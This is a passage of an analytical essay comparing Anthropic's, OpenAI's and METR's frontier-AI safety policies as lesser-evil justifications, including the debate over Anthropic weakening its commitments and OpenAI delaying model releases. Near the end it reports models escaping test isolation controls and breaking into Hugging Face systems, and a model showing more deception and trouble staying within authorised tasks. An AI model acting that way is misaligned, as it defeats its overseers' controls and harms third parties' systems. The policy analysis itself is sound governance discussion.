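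Anthropic must still keep the protections it promised to maintain whatever competitors do. If it judges that the industry's AI poses a high absolute risk, and it goes ahead partly because other companies' systems are dangerous anyway, it must report how it compares with those companies, what good continuing would do and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that reasoning plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

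Anthropic's promise to delay when it is well ahead fits the necessity condition, since a developer with no close rival has nobody to forestall. But the promise applies only when there is *clear* evidence that no competitor is near, which will be rare because companies keep their unreleased models secret. A lesser-evil justification instead requires whoever endangers other people to have evidence that the emergency is real. By Anthropic's standard, the physicists at Los Alamos could have gone on racing against a German bomb until they had clear evidence that the Germans weren't close to one.

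Williams and Freund describe the same reversal. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if competitors had weaker ones. For future capabilities, it now starts from a lower level and promises more only if competitors do the same or it has a clear lead. A single careless company can also release Anthropic from the second commitment in the table. If there are five relevant competitors and each independently has an 80% chance of meeting the standard, all five will meet it only about a third of the time. Mowshowitz adds that the older exception applied when another developer had passed a threshold or was about to, whereas Anthropic is now willing to pass one first.

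A defender can fairly say that Anthropic couldn't promise to pause without giving a careless rival the lead. But it could make a smaller commitment, such as matching the rival's capabilities without exceeding them, or accepting a stated loss of revenue to do more testing.

### Benefits, costs and rights

The three policies can be compared on the conditions for a lesser-evil justification and on openness. Openness matters because the people at risk have not consented.

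| | Necessity | Proportionality | Openness | Least harmful option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's clause | Exhaust other ways of stopping the danger | Others' scaling must be unacceptably dangerous | Tell staff, board and authorities that one's own scaling is unsafe | Keep giving priority to protective measures |
| OpenAI's clause | Confirm that the rival has acted | Overall risk must not meaningfully rise | Announce the change and share evidence | Stay more protective than the rival |
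| Anthropic's version 3.4 | Report efforts to encourage regulation | Benefits must justify the risks | Publish reports on absolute and, where relevant, marginal risk | Try to match better safeguards of similar cost |

The policies are weakest on proportionality. The developer in the earlier example averts 10 percentage points of risk and imposes 7, so the overall risk falls and OpenAI's test would not block it. It would probably pass Anthropic's test too, since Anthropic aims to ensure "that the benefits of our models exceed their costs". A five-times rule would forbid it. In effect, both companies have set *k* at or near 1.

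Anthropic also doesn't limit the benefits to averted catastrophes. To justify proceeding, it may count the advantages of advancing the frontier, including considerations related to its mission. Faster medical research could presumably count, though Carlsmith, who works there, denies that such gains justify the present risk of building superintelligence. Anthropic does not mention a right against the risk or ask whether the people exposed to it would agree. This omission would matter less if something else addressed those questions, as consent forms do in a hospital whose infection rules don't discuss patients' rights.

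The term "marginal risk" adds to the problem. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The necessity condition depends on whether those risks are in fact unavoidable, and a company that lobbies for regulation must think they are partly avoidable. The analysis also makes it easy for a developer to subtract its rival's risk from its own before anyone has compared the two.

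Anthropic's policy is better than OpenAI's in one respect, because it commits the company to disclosing when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk competitors already create. If Anthropic also published separate estimates of the risk it imposes and the risk it averts, people who think *k* should be 5 or 10 could check the result using those values.

### A broken promise?

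Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, mocked Anthropic for asking people to trust its safety promises in 2024 and then saying, in effect, "Nvm" (never mind) in 2026. Mowshowitz's criticism is more detailed. He admits that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, and thinks it better to announce a retreat early than to break a promise when it becomes hard to keep. But employees had told outsiders that the policy bound the company. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had rebuked a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Some people decided how far to support Anthropic based on such assurances.

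Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping the company's model training would not help anyone, and denied that the company had made a U-turn. One participant in the debate noticed that critics of the change tended to speak of promises and duties, while its defenders spoke of the greater good. Oliver Habryka thought both were right. He thought that Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy because it was unworkable, but that people who break promises should still answer for it. In Thomson's terms, Anthropic may have infringed a claim without violating it, in which case it would owe something to those who relied on its word.

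The old promise may also have contributed to the emergency that Anthropic now cites. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, argued that the company and its staff had used these commitments to make the case for voluntary measures when governments were more open to strict regulation. If so, Anthropic helped cause the lack of regulation that it gives as a reason for weakening them. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that the aim had been to show that such commitments worked, so that governments could write them into law. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish safety frameworks, which gives his reply some support, but none of those laws has removed the competitive pressure.

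Mowshowitz's other main complaint is that Anthropic decides for itself whether it has made a "strong argument". He asks whether anyone would trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to do the same. Anthropic has promised outside review of its reports, but for now it must arrange a review only when a report both covers highly capable models and omits important information, or when the Trust asks.

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to see more good in it. Anthropic has not lowered its existing safeguards, and it now reports on the dangers of models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund think a company should be honest about its constraints rather than leave promises in place that it won't keep. They also argue that if Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and relied on the old escape clause, it would have had an incentive to claim it was adding little risk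 even when it was adding a lot. This argument is persuasive about the old clause, but the new policy creates the same incentive because it still lets Anthropic proceed on the basis of a marginal risk analysis. Williams and Freund also point out that, by Anthropic's own logic, a collective problem calls for strong regulation, and that the company's efforts to obtain it seem to lag behind.

They also worry about imitation. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's, and some might copy the weaker commitments without adopting the new reports. That would make the premise that rivals are careless truer.

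### OpenAI holds back a model

Karnofsky did not believe that such a policy would make any leading company slow down significantly on its own. OpenAI gave some evidence against this within months. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company committed to slowing Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

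By then OpenAI's models had already escaped from a test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how they got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. The company had also tightened its monitoring, which took about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

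In September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. Later that month it shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. In November OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

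OpenAI did not make any of this conditional on its competitors doing the same. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A developer that names OpenAI as the rival it must beat now has to explain why a company that stopped work over safety would not do so again. The episode also shows that a leading company can accept a delay and stay in business, which makes it harder for others to claim they have no choice.

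It is unclear how much restraint this showed. The pause lasted two weeks, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. At the end of that month, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, and they praised commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back, because customers don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. A company would find it harder to shelve a model that served its customers well and mainly endangered other people if a competitor were about to release an equivalent.
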